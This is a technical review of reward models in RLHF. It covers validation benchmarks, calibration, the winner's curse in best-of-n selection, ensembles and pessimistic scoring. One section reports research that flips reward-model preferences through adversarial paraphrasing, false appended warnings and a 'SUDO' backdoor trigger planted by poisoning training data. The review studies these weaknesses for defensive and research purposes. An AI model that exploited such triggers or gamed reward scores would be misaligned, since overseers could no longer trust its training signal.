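Whether this saves labelling effort depends on how annotators find the best response. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament, which needs 15 comparisons for 16 responses. They give the number of comparisons as log₂N, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. Labelling 2,048 pairs this way would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. The method saves effort only if people can pick the best of 16 much faster than they could by tournament, as they might with images but probably not with long answers.

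The formula also shows that the gap between two responses grows with the share of other responses that fall between them, so developers can widen the gaps that matter by changing which responses they sample. On a safety dataset, accuracy improved when the researchers sampled more low-scoring responses before forming the pairs, and fell substantially when they sampled more high-scoring ones. In grade-school mathematics, accuracy also fell when they sampled more of the highest-scoring answers, probably because fewer responses then lay between a plausible mistake and a correct solution. All these tests measured accuracy, and the researchers leave the effect on policies to future work.

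### How large the effects are compared with data quality

The best-replicated finding, which concerns the pairs more than the loss, is that reward models learn more from pairs with a large difference in quality when labels are noisy or scarce. Sun et al. and Pukdee et al. both found this, but they used reward models as annotators, so the finding still needs a test with people.

The evidence on preference strength is mixed. The margin term helped in Llama 2, though less as Meta's data grew, and gave no overall gain in Wang and colleagues' matched comparison. The evidence for the scaled loss comes from one dataset with fewer than 7,000 pairs. If strength labels mainly make up for a shortage of comparisons, the scaled loss's advantage might also shrink with more data, but nobody has tested this directly. The classifier's advantage and the benefits of grouped scores have each been reported by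 only one research team.

Data quality has a much larger effect than the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results on the part of RewardBench where a model must choose between a good chat answer and a great one. Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters scored no more than 60% after training on any of three older preference datasets, and above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, which is smaller and more carefully labelled. On the same part of the benchmark, models trained from Llama 3.1 with the three Bradley-Terry losses scored between 78.5% and 83.5%. The datasets also differed in their prompts and responses, so better labels may not explain the whole gain of more than 20 points.

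## How reward models are validated, and what the scores predict

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which developers keep out of training so that a model can't do well by memorising the labels. Measuring accuracy takes little compute and doesn't require training a policy. Random guessing scores 50%, but a perfect model's score is less obvious because the people who label the pairs disagree.

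### Why accuracy has a ceiling

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be. If a share p of annotators prefer response A, with p above one half, a perfect reward model scores A higher and matches a randomly chosen annotator's label with probability p. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.84 and so limits accuracy to about 84% if all pairs are equally hard.

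Pairs aren't equally hard, and this lowers the ceiling on accuracy. In the most extreme case, annotators would all agree on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 55%. Two annotators would still agree about 72.6% of the time, but a perfect model would also match only 72.6% of the labels. The ceiling for that dataset is therefore between 73%, in this extreme case, and 84%, if all pairs were equally hard. An accuracy in the sixties, like Meta's for Llama 2, may be closer to the limit than it looks.

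Developers can raise the ceiling on test accuracy by taking the majority of several labels for each test pair, or by testing only on pairs where all annotators agree, as Nie and colleagues did, though this leaves out the contested cases. Neither method removes a bias that annotators share. If annotators favour long answers, a reward model that also favours long answers will be more accurate on the test.

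### Calibration

Accuracy ignores the size of the score gap. A reward model gets the same credit for a correct prediction at 0.51 as for one at 0.99. Calibration is the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies, and the usual measure of it is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability and computes

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |f_m − p_m|

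Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number, p_m is the average predicted probability in the bin, and f_m is the share of those predictions that came true.

Suppose a reward model gives its predicted winner a probability of 0.90 in 1,000 pairs and is right in 780 of them. The model is overconfident on these pairs, with a gap of |0.78 − 0.90| = 0.12. If the test set has another 1,000 pairs predicted at 0.60, and the model is right in 590 of them, their gap is 0.01. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.065.

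This kind of overconfidence is easy to reduce. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a score gap of 2.20 and a probability of 0.78 to a gap of 1.27, so multiplying every score by 0.58 lowers the 0.90 predictions to 0.78 and removes the larger calibration error. It also lowers the 0.60 predictions to 0.56, which is slightly too low, but the ECE still falls to 0.016. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the responses doesn't change. But in reinforcement learning, the rescaling has the same effect as raising the KL coefficient β by about 74%.

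*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts every test pair in both orders when it computes the expected calibration error (ECE). Preference data usually list the winner first. If each pair counted only in that order, the first response would always win, and a model could look well calibrated only by being certain that it would. With both orders included, a useless model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE is informative only alongside good accuracy. A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel within a bin, for instance when a model is overconfident about poems and underconfident about mathematics.

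### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024), which Wang and colleagues used to compare losses, gave researchers a shared test set for reward models from different developers. It contains pairs of responses covering chat, reasoning and safety. Its sources include existing chatbot evaluations, pairs of correct and buggy code, and requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse. Scores soon rose above 90%. Many of the prompts came from public benchmarks that developers use to test their finished language models, so a reward model could score well partly because its developers had already worked on those prompts.

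*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In all but one category, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest, so random guessing gives 25%. The final score is the average of the six domain scores, weighted equally.

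The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives its results and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors, often deep in the text | 84.6 | 75.5 |
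| Precise instructions | 160 | they break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | a wrong result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | the wrong choice between helping and refusing | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | they answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | invalid answers to a question with many valid ones | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

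These were the best results in mid-2025. Language models have improved a lot since, so a current model might well be a better judge. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, evaluates judges on it, but leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each other domain for development. That leaves only 60 prompts on precise instructions, so a score near 60% there has a standard error of about 6 points.

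Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. Some of that drop comes from the format, because the model must prefer the right response to three wrong ones instead of one. If it prefers the right response to any one wrong response 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it beats all three only 73% of the time. Real errors probably tend to occur together, which would make the effect smaller.

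How the researchers produced the wrong responses also affects the difficulty. For factuality, some wrong responses contain errors that language models made unprompted, and others contain errors that models were told to insert. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect, so a benchmark made only of inserted errors would overstate their ability. For precise instructions, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so they are similar in general quality and differ mainly in whether they follow the instruction. The researchers also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, and used 20 models to write the responses so that no reward model would benefit too much.

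The Ties domain tests for the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues described. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores. Suppose it gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and a wrong answer 3.9. The order is right, but the model loses some credit because the gap between the two correct answers (0.8) is larger than the gap between "green" and the wrong answer (0.3). A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from the wrong answer to "green".

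Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models and found that the usual advice to stop after one pass over the data does not always hold. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a second pass raised one model's score from 60.0 to 63.5, and a third lowered it to 61.9. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, every extra pass lowered the score. The choice of starting model mattered at least as much. With the same combined training data, reward models built on different 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 scored from 64.9 (no instruction tuning) to 72.8 (Meta's instruction-tuned version).

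### Whether a better score gives a better policy

Developers use these benchmarks to avoid the compute needed to train a policy with every candidate reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies with nine reward models to find out which low-compute measurements predict how well the trained policy performs.

They first assembled two test sets. One has 16,038 votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena on pairs of answers. The other has 2,555 prompts from benchmarks with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model, some correct and some not. This second set resembles training, where a reward model must tell apart several attempts by the same policy. On it, the best reward model picked the correct attempt over an incorrect one 69% of the time on average, and only 59% of the time on graduate-level science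 questions. On the Arena votes, the best reward model matched users' choices 66.6% of the time, and a combination of language-model judges matched them 68.6% of the time. We can't tell how close these two figures are to the highest achievable score without knowing how often two users would agree with each other.

Next, the researchers used each reward model to train a policy. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. Each reward model scored all the responses, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt was paired, as the preferred one, with a response whose rank among the 16 was drawn at random. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, keeping everything else the same, and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

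All nine reward models had done well on RewardBench. Five of the policies trained with them scored above the original model's 1178 points, and the other four scored slightly below it, with 1172 to 1176. The best policy scored 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the original. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

A reward model's accuracy on the Arena votes predicted the policies' scores best. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their measurements and the policies' scores. RewardBench results correlated negatively with those scores. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt was a better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models against each other barely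 predicted the policies' scores.

Nine policies are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers examined 12 measurements in 12 domains, so some would have correlated well by chance. The votes used as a test and the votes used to judge the policies also came from the same website, whose users may share tastes in style. Adjusting the policies' scores for style slightly lowered the correlations with accuracy on votes but didn't change those with correctness. The negative result for RewardBench applies only to reward models that score near the top of it, so the benchmark may still separate bad reward models from good ones.

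Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-n selection. Each reward model chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations, across seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it chose. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy because, with stronger ones, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

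The result for reinforcement learning was quite different. They trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine benchmarks. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO, and 60.3 when Tulu's developers trained it with DPO instead. The table shows the results for five of the 17 reward models.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
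|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Skywork only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The three reward models trained on flipped labels produced clearly worse policies, so the benchmark identifies bad reward models. It was not useful for ranking the others. Nine reward models that matched the policy in both their starting network and their training prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark, yet the policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, barely improved the policy. Across the 14 reward models with ordinary labels, the correlation between benchmark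 score and PPO result is about −0.7, calculated from the published figures.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. PPO worked worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or had been trained on a different set of prompts. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model, yet the difference between them was enough to remove most of the gain. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty. Other benchmarks, including Frick and colleagues', had the same problem. However, the evidence comes from a single policy, and only three of the reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

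Best-of-n may be less sensitive to reward model errors because it leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model eventually has to score responses unlike any in the benchmark. The experiments with ensembles on human data confirm that reward models with the same accuracy can perform differently at that stage.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can also be accurate and still improve a policy very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this happens when the model's scores barely vary across the responses the policy writes. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the average score of the policy's responses. If all the scores are close to that average, each update changes the policy very little, even if the reward model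 ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, each with probability one third, and their true rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0. Two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
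| Standard deviation of scores | | 0.016 | 0.45 |

Suppose the policy stores one number per response and a softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 1 changes each number by the response's probability times its score minus the average score, with the subtraction done first. With the first reward model, the numbers change by +0.007, 0 and −0.007, and the policy's average true reward rises from 0.600 to 0.602. With the second, they change by +0.09, +0.12 and −0.21, and the average true reward rises to 0.658. The second reward model is less accurate, but it improves the policy about 26 times as much in this step.

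The second reward model's advantage would disappear with enough training. A policy trained on it would settle on B, which has a true reward of 0.8, while one trained on the first would slowly move to A. But developers stop training long before that because of cost and over-optimisation, and a KL penalty can outweigh score differences as small as 0.02.

In this example one could multiply the first model's scores by 28, and many training algorithms do rescale rewards. Rescaling also magnifies any noise in the scores, so it helps only if the small differences are reliable. It can't help when a reward model has large score gaps between kinds of response the policy never writes and tiny gaps between the kinds it does write.

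Accuracy on a benchmark can't detect this problem because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. The benchmark's responses also come from many language models, while the variation that matters is among one policy's responses. A reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's badly, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Low variation might be one reason the Llama-based reward models improved Tulu so little, but testing this would require measuring how widely their scores vary on Tulu's own responses.

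### Other datasets and reworded responses

Ordinary held-out pairs come from the same annotators, prompts and language models as the training pairs. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on other datasets meant to measure the same quality. They used three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness, trained each model on one dataset, and tested it on all three for that quality.

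Their 8-billion-parameter reward models learned from labels produced by a smaller model, rather than directly from human labels. The smaller model, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on the original labels for half the training data and then labelled the other half. This setup was meant to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The main measure was how many percentage points the larger model gained over the smaller one.

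Gains on the training dataset often shrank on other datasets. A Qwen model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset's test and by 0.52 on another test, RAIL. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 with a different method showed the opposite pattern, gaining 9.95 and 6.25 points on the two other helpfulness datasets but scoring 15.67 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3 itself.

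Le and colleagues suspected that training pulls the network's hidden states towards features specific to one dataset. They added a penalty on the squared distance between the hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original network. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised the gain on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It gave the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

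Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a reward model is trained on one dataset and tested on another, because the annotators followed different instructions and may disagree about what "helpful" means. A model that had learned one group's standard perfectly would still contradict some of the other group's labels. The tests can't distinguish this disagreement from a failure to generalise. Either way, the published accuracy of a downloaded reward model may not apply to a developer's own users.

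*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines much smaller changes. The researchers took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and reworded them without changing their substance, to see if the ranking reversed. In the first method, they computed which words most affected each response's score, had GPT-4o replace those words with synonyms, and repeated this until the ranking reversed. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model at first scored a reply suggesting deep breaths higher than one expressing gladness about the drinking. After both replies were paraphrased, the ranking reversed.

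The second method added a sentence to each response. The better response got a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one got a statement that it was helpful and safe. This also reversed preferences, even on a question as simple as when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The edit is arguably not harmless, since a false warning does make an answer worse. The third method applies to reward models whose training data an attacker has tampered with. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt then reverses the ranking.

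These examples show that such flips exist, but because the paraphrasing continued until it succeeded, they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewording causes them. For reinforcement learning, whether flips exist may matter more than how often they occur, because training also favours wording that raises the policy's score. The researchers reduced the errors without retraining the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates hidden states into many features, to find features that the altered text activated unusually strongly, and then suppressed those features.

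### Estimates of uncertainty

A reward model would be safer to use if it also indicated when its scores were unreliable. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate how uncertain a score is. The first is an ensemble of 20 small output networks on top of a shared, frozen language model. The second is an ensemble of 8 sets of small trainable adjustments throughout the network. The third randomly switches off parts of the final hidden state 20 times and measures how much the reward varies. The fourth fits a single linear output layer and calculates how precisely the training data determine its weights.

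Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty, which together define an interval. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4, and their intervals extend 0.3 either way, the intervals don't overlap and the prediction counts as confident. The implied probability that people prefer the first response then lies between 0.55 and 0.80. A good method is confident about many of its correct predictions and few of its wrong ones.

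Comparisons don't determine the constant added to all of a reward model's scores, so members of an ensemble can appear to disagree when they don't. If one member scores two responses 1.2 and 0.4 and another scores them 4.2 and 3.4, they agree completely about the preference, but the standard deviation of their scores for each response is 2.1. The researchers therefore added a centring penalty to each member's loss.

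They trained the methods on three preference datasets, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. The linear layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small output networks on one of the datasets. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method. Models that Liu and colleagues had already trained as reward models gave better results than general-purpose ones, especially for the two methods that leave the language model frozen. This advantage may come largely from extra data, since those models had learned from 26 million preference pairs and the new datasets had at most 273,000.

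Larger networks were more accurate, but gains in the combined measure of accuracy and confidence shrank, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. In the networks they examined most closely, the expected calibration error stayed below 0.1 for all four methods. Since one answer in every RewardBench pair is supposed to be clearly better, this error compares the model's confidence with how often it is right, not with how divided people would be. The researchers did not use the estimates in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the test.

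## Why optimising an estimated reward goes wrong, and what conservative scoring does

A reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over everything a policy generates, they average above zero among the highest-scoring responses, because a positive error raises the score. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour high scores, so they favour responses that the reward model overrates.

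### Selection on error

Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-n then returns the response with the largest error. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77, so the chosen response scores about 1.77 points higher than a typical one despite being no better. With 12,500 responses, the average rises to 3.9. The average is at most √(2 log n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n.

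This is the *winner's curse*, named after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize the most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that it can arise even when a model is highly accurate on its training data.

Responses usually differ in quality, so picking the highest-scoring one brings some real improvement. If quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, the fraction of the winner's lead that is real is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares this to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses is expected to score 2.50 points above the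 mean, of which 1.25 points reflect higher quality.

The bias is worse when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a change makes a policy 1 point worse, and a developer measures the effect with an error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average, so a loss of 1 point appears as a gain of about 0.5 points.

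In the example with 16 responses of varying quality, half of the winner's lead is real no matter how many responses are drawn, so choosing from more responses keeps improving the true quality. Ordinary selection on error therefore explains why the proxy reward overstates the gain, but not why true quality eventually falls. For quality to fall, the errors have to grow faster than the quality as scores rise. This can happen when the reward model has little data about the highest-scoring responses or when its errors are occasionally enormous.

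### Independent and shared errors

If five reward models make independent errors, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of 16 equally good responses is then overrated by 0.79 instead of 1.77. But reward models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error with standard deviation

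√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With five models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.92, and the winner's score is still 1.62 points too high. The table shows how much the winner is overrated in other cases.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 1.37 | 1.62 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.25 | 1.58 |

At a correlation of 0.8, five models already bring most of the benefit that any number could.

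Some errors come from limited data. When the comparisons leave a question open, models with different random seeds may settle it differently, and averaging them helps. More labels help too, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats the problem as choosing among responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, using M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The average gain in true reward is then at most

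σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. If p is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 5.3 to 9.9. A developer could then use 4.6 more nats of KL divergence, and the limit on the gain would rise by 37%. The bound holds however one fits the reward model, because in this analysis the comparisons give no information about responses that appear in none of them. Real networks do generalise to such responses, and the analysis accounts for this only crudely, through p.

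Other errors affect every model in the ensemble. If annotators mistake confidence for accuracy, each model learns the same mistake, and more labels from the same people reinforce it. Models can also share an error about responses unlike those in the data. Suppose annotators compared summaries of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. Five reward models might each learn to add between 0.48 and 0.52 points per 100 words. For a 1,000-word summary, they would add between 4.8 and 5.2 points for length alone. Their close agreement would suggest low uncertainty, even though the training data contained no summaries that long.

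Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles can miss over-optimisation because optimisation can move a policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) contains a simple example of such an error. A straight line fitted to data from randomly assigned treatments gives accurate, well-calibrated predictions. The line rises, so the largest treatment appears to be the best. But there are few data points near the largest treatment, and the real outcome there is zero. Testing the line on fresh data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem, because those data are sparse there too.

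### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that taking the mean of several reward models' scores is not conservative, since one model that greatly overrates a response can still raise it above better ones. Besides the mean, they tried the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues added the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

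Suppose five reward models give response A the scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 4.5, and response B the scores 2.3, 2.4, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.3. Four of the five models score B higher.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.50 | 2.30 | A |
| Median | 2.00 | 2.30 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 2.20 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 2.30 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.50 | 2.24 | B |

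The variance here is the average squared distance from the mean, 1.004 for A and 0.004 for B. A's mean is 0.2 higher, so the variance rule prefers B only if λ is above 0.2. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubled, the means would double but the variances would quadruple, and the rule would prefer B for any λ above 0.1. The standard deviation doubles along with the mean, so the standard-deviation rule gives the same order at any scale.

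The minimum needs no such setting. Coste and colleagues argue that it prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. But one low score can also get a good response rejected. If response A had scored 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 0.5, four models would have put it well ahead of B, but its minimum would be only 0.5. The variance and standard deviation rules would reject it too, because they penalise disagreement whether the odd score is too high or too low. Only the mean and the median would still rank A above B.

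A conservative score can also be more accurate without leading to a better choice. In the example of 16 equally good responses, suppose a developer uses the minimum of five models with independent errors. The winner's combined score is within 0.1 of its true quality on average, because taking the minimum lowers the score by about as much as selecting the highest scorer raises it. With 12,500 responses, the score would be about 1.1 too high. In both cases the choice is no better than random, since all the responses are equally good.

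### Why the models need a common zero point

Comparisons determine each reward model's scores for a prompt only up to an added constant. Averaging the models' scores is safe because the constants shift every response's average equally. The other rules for combining scores can give meaningless results because the constants can change how the responses rank.

Subtracting 3 from both of the fifth model's scores for responses A and B leaves its predicted preference unchanged. A's scores are now 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 1.5, and B's are 2.3, 2.4, 2.2, 2.3 and −0.7. A now wins under the minimum rule, by 1.5 to −0.7. It also wins under the variance and standard deviation rules, because the models now seem to disagree far more about B. The median still favours B, but other constants would change that too. If the fifth model kept its original scores, and we added 10 to both scores from two of the other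 models and subtracted 10 from both scores from the remaining two, the fifth model would always supply the median and A would win by 4.5 to 2.3.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

Here η is a small positive number. The penalty is zero when the two scores are opposites, such as 0.4 and −0.4. With η at 0.01, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.026, and scores of 4.2 and 3.4 incur 0.58, though all three pairs have the same gap. The gradient of the penalty is the same for both scores, so it moves them up or down together without shrinking the gap. Penalising the square of each score separately would also shrink the gap.

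The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the constants for new prompts are comparable only as far as the centring generalises. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, have no free constant, so they don't need centring.

### Pessimism and coverage

Conservative rules have a theoretical basis in *pessimism*, the principle of judging each option by the lowest value consistent with the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that a policy chosen this way can succeed where one that maximises the fitted Bradley-Terry reward fails. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which corresponds to training only the output layer of a reward model.

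Their proof uses an example with four responses. In the version below, the true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The data consist of many comparisons between responses 1 and 2 and one between responses 2 and 3.

| Response | Features | True reward | Plain estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.55 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.60 |
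| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Response 3 is better than response 2, but under the Bradley-Terry model the annotator prefers response 2 with probability 27%. If that happens, the only evidence about the first feature is wrong, and the fit gives that feature a large positive weight, 1.4 in the table. The policy then chooses response 1, which is one point worse than response 4. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 don't help, because both have the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many of these comparisons are made.

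Suppose that, given the data, the first weight could be off by up to 3 and the second by up to 0.05. The pessimistic estimates for responses 1 and 2 are then far below zero, and response 4 has the highest. As the number of comparisons n grows, the loss from choosing this way shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The guarantee requires *coverage*, which means that the comparisons contain enough information about the features of the best policy's responses. Response 4 never appears in the data, but the data cover it well. Responses 3 and 4 differ only in the second feature, as do responses 1 and 2, so every comparison between responses 1 and 2 also measures the difference in reward between responses 3 and 4. The data don't have to cover bad responses, because pessimism can at worst rate them too low. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the guarantee still applies to any other policy that they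 cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when coverage is good, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

They ran into the problem of the free constant too. If all responses share a feature, comparisons can't determine its weight, and every response's reward seems infinitely uncertain. They solve this by subtracting the features of a reference response from those of every other response.

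Taking the minimum score across an ensemble is a rough version of this method. It covers only five fitted models, rather than all the weights that fit the data well enough. The minimum is more cautious in one respect, because the lowest score can come from a different model for each response, while Zhu and colleagues look for the single set of weights that gives the policy the lowest score overall.

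The theory is much weaker for full neural networks. Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly usable with them, and their error bound for non-linear rewards contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data. They suggest that a KL penalty serves a similar purpose by keeping the policy near responses the data cover. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that worst-case methods of this kind account for the finite number of preference pairs, but not for flaws in what the network learned before it saw any preferences.

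### Too many samples in best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied the idea of coverage to choosing among samples from a fixed policy. They measure coverage by how much the ideal policy π* would raise the probability of its responses above the probability the base policy π₀ gives them:

C = average over responses y from π* of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, and the base policy gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. A larger C means worse coverage. The reward model's root mean squared error on the base policy's responses is ε. The *regret* of the resulting policy is how far its true reward falls short of the ideal policy's.

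A low ε doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is perfect, except that one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, so ε is 0.01, and a test on ordinary responses would almost certainly miss the flaw. Best-of-n with 16 samples draws such a response on one prompt in 625, but with 12,500 samples it draws one on 71% of prompts, and will choose it unless another response also has the top score.

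Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method, there are cases with regret of at least a quarter of √C · ε. For best-of-n they prove an upper bound that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constant factors, is

C · log(1/ε) / n + √n · ε

The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the sum is 0.56 at n = 100, falls to 0.31 near n = 440, and rises to 1.0 at n = 10,000. A rising bound doesn't prove that regret rises, but the researchers also construct cases where regret grows in proportion to √n.

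Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can have regret proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible methods have regret proportional to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to a tenth would then reduce the regret by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. Best-of-n reaches the better rate if the ideal policy doesn't raise any single response's probability too much. This condition is easier to meet when answers are simply right or wrong.

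To do better in general, Huang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. Instead of multiplying a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), the ideal policy then multiplies it by

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

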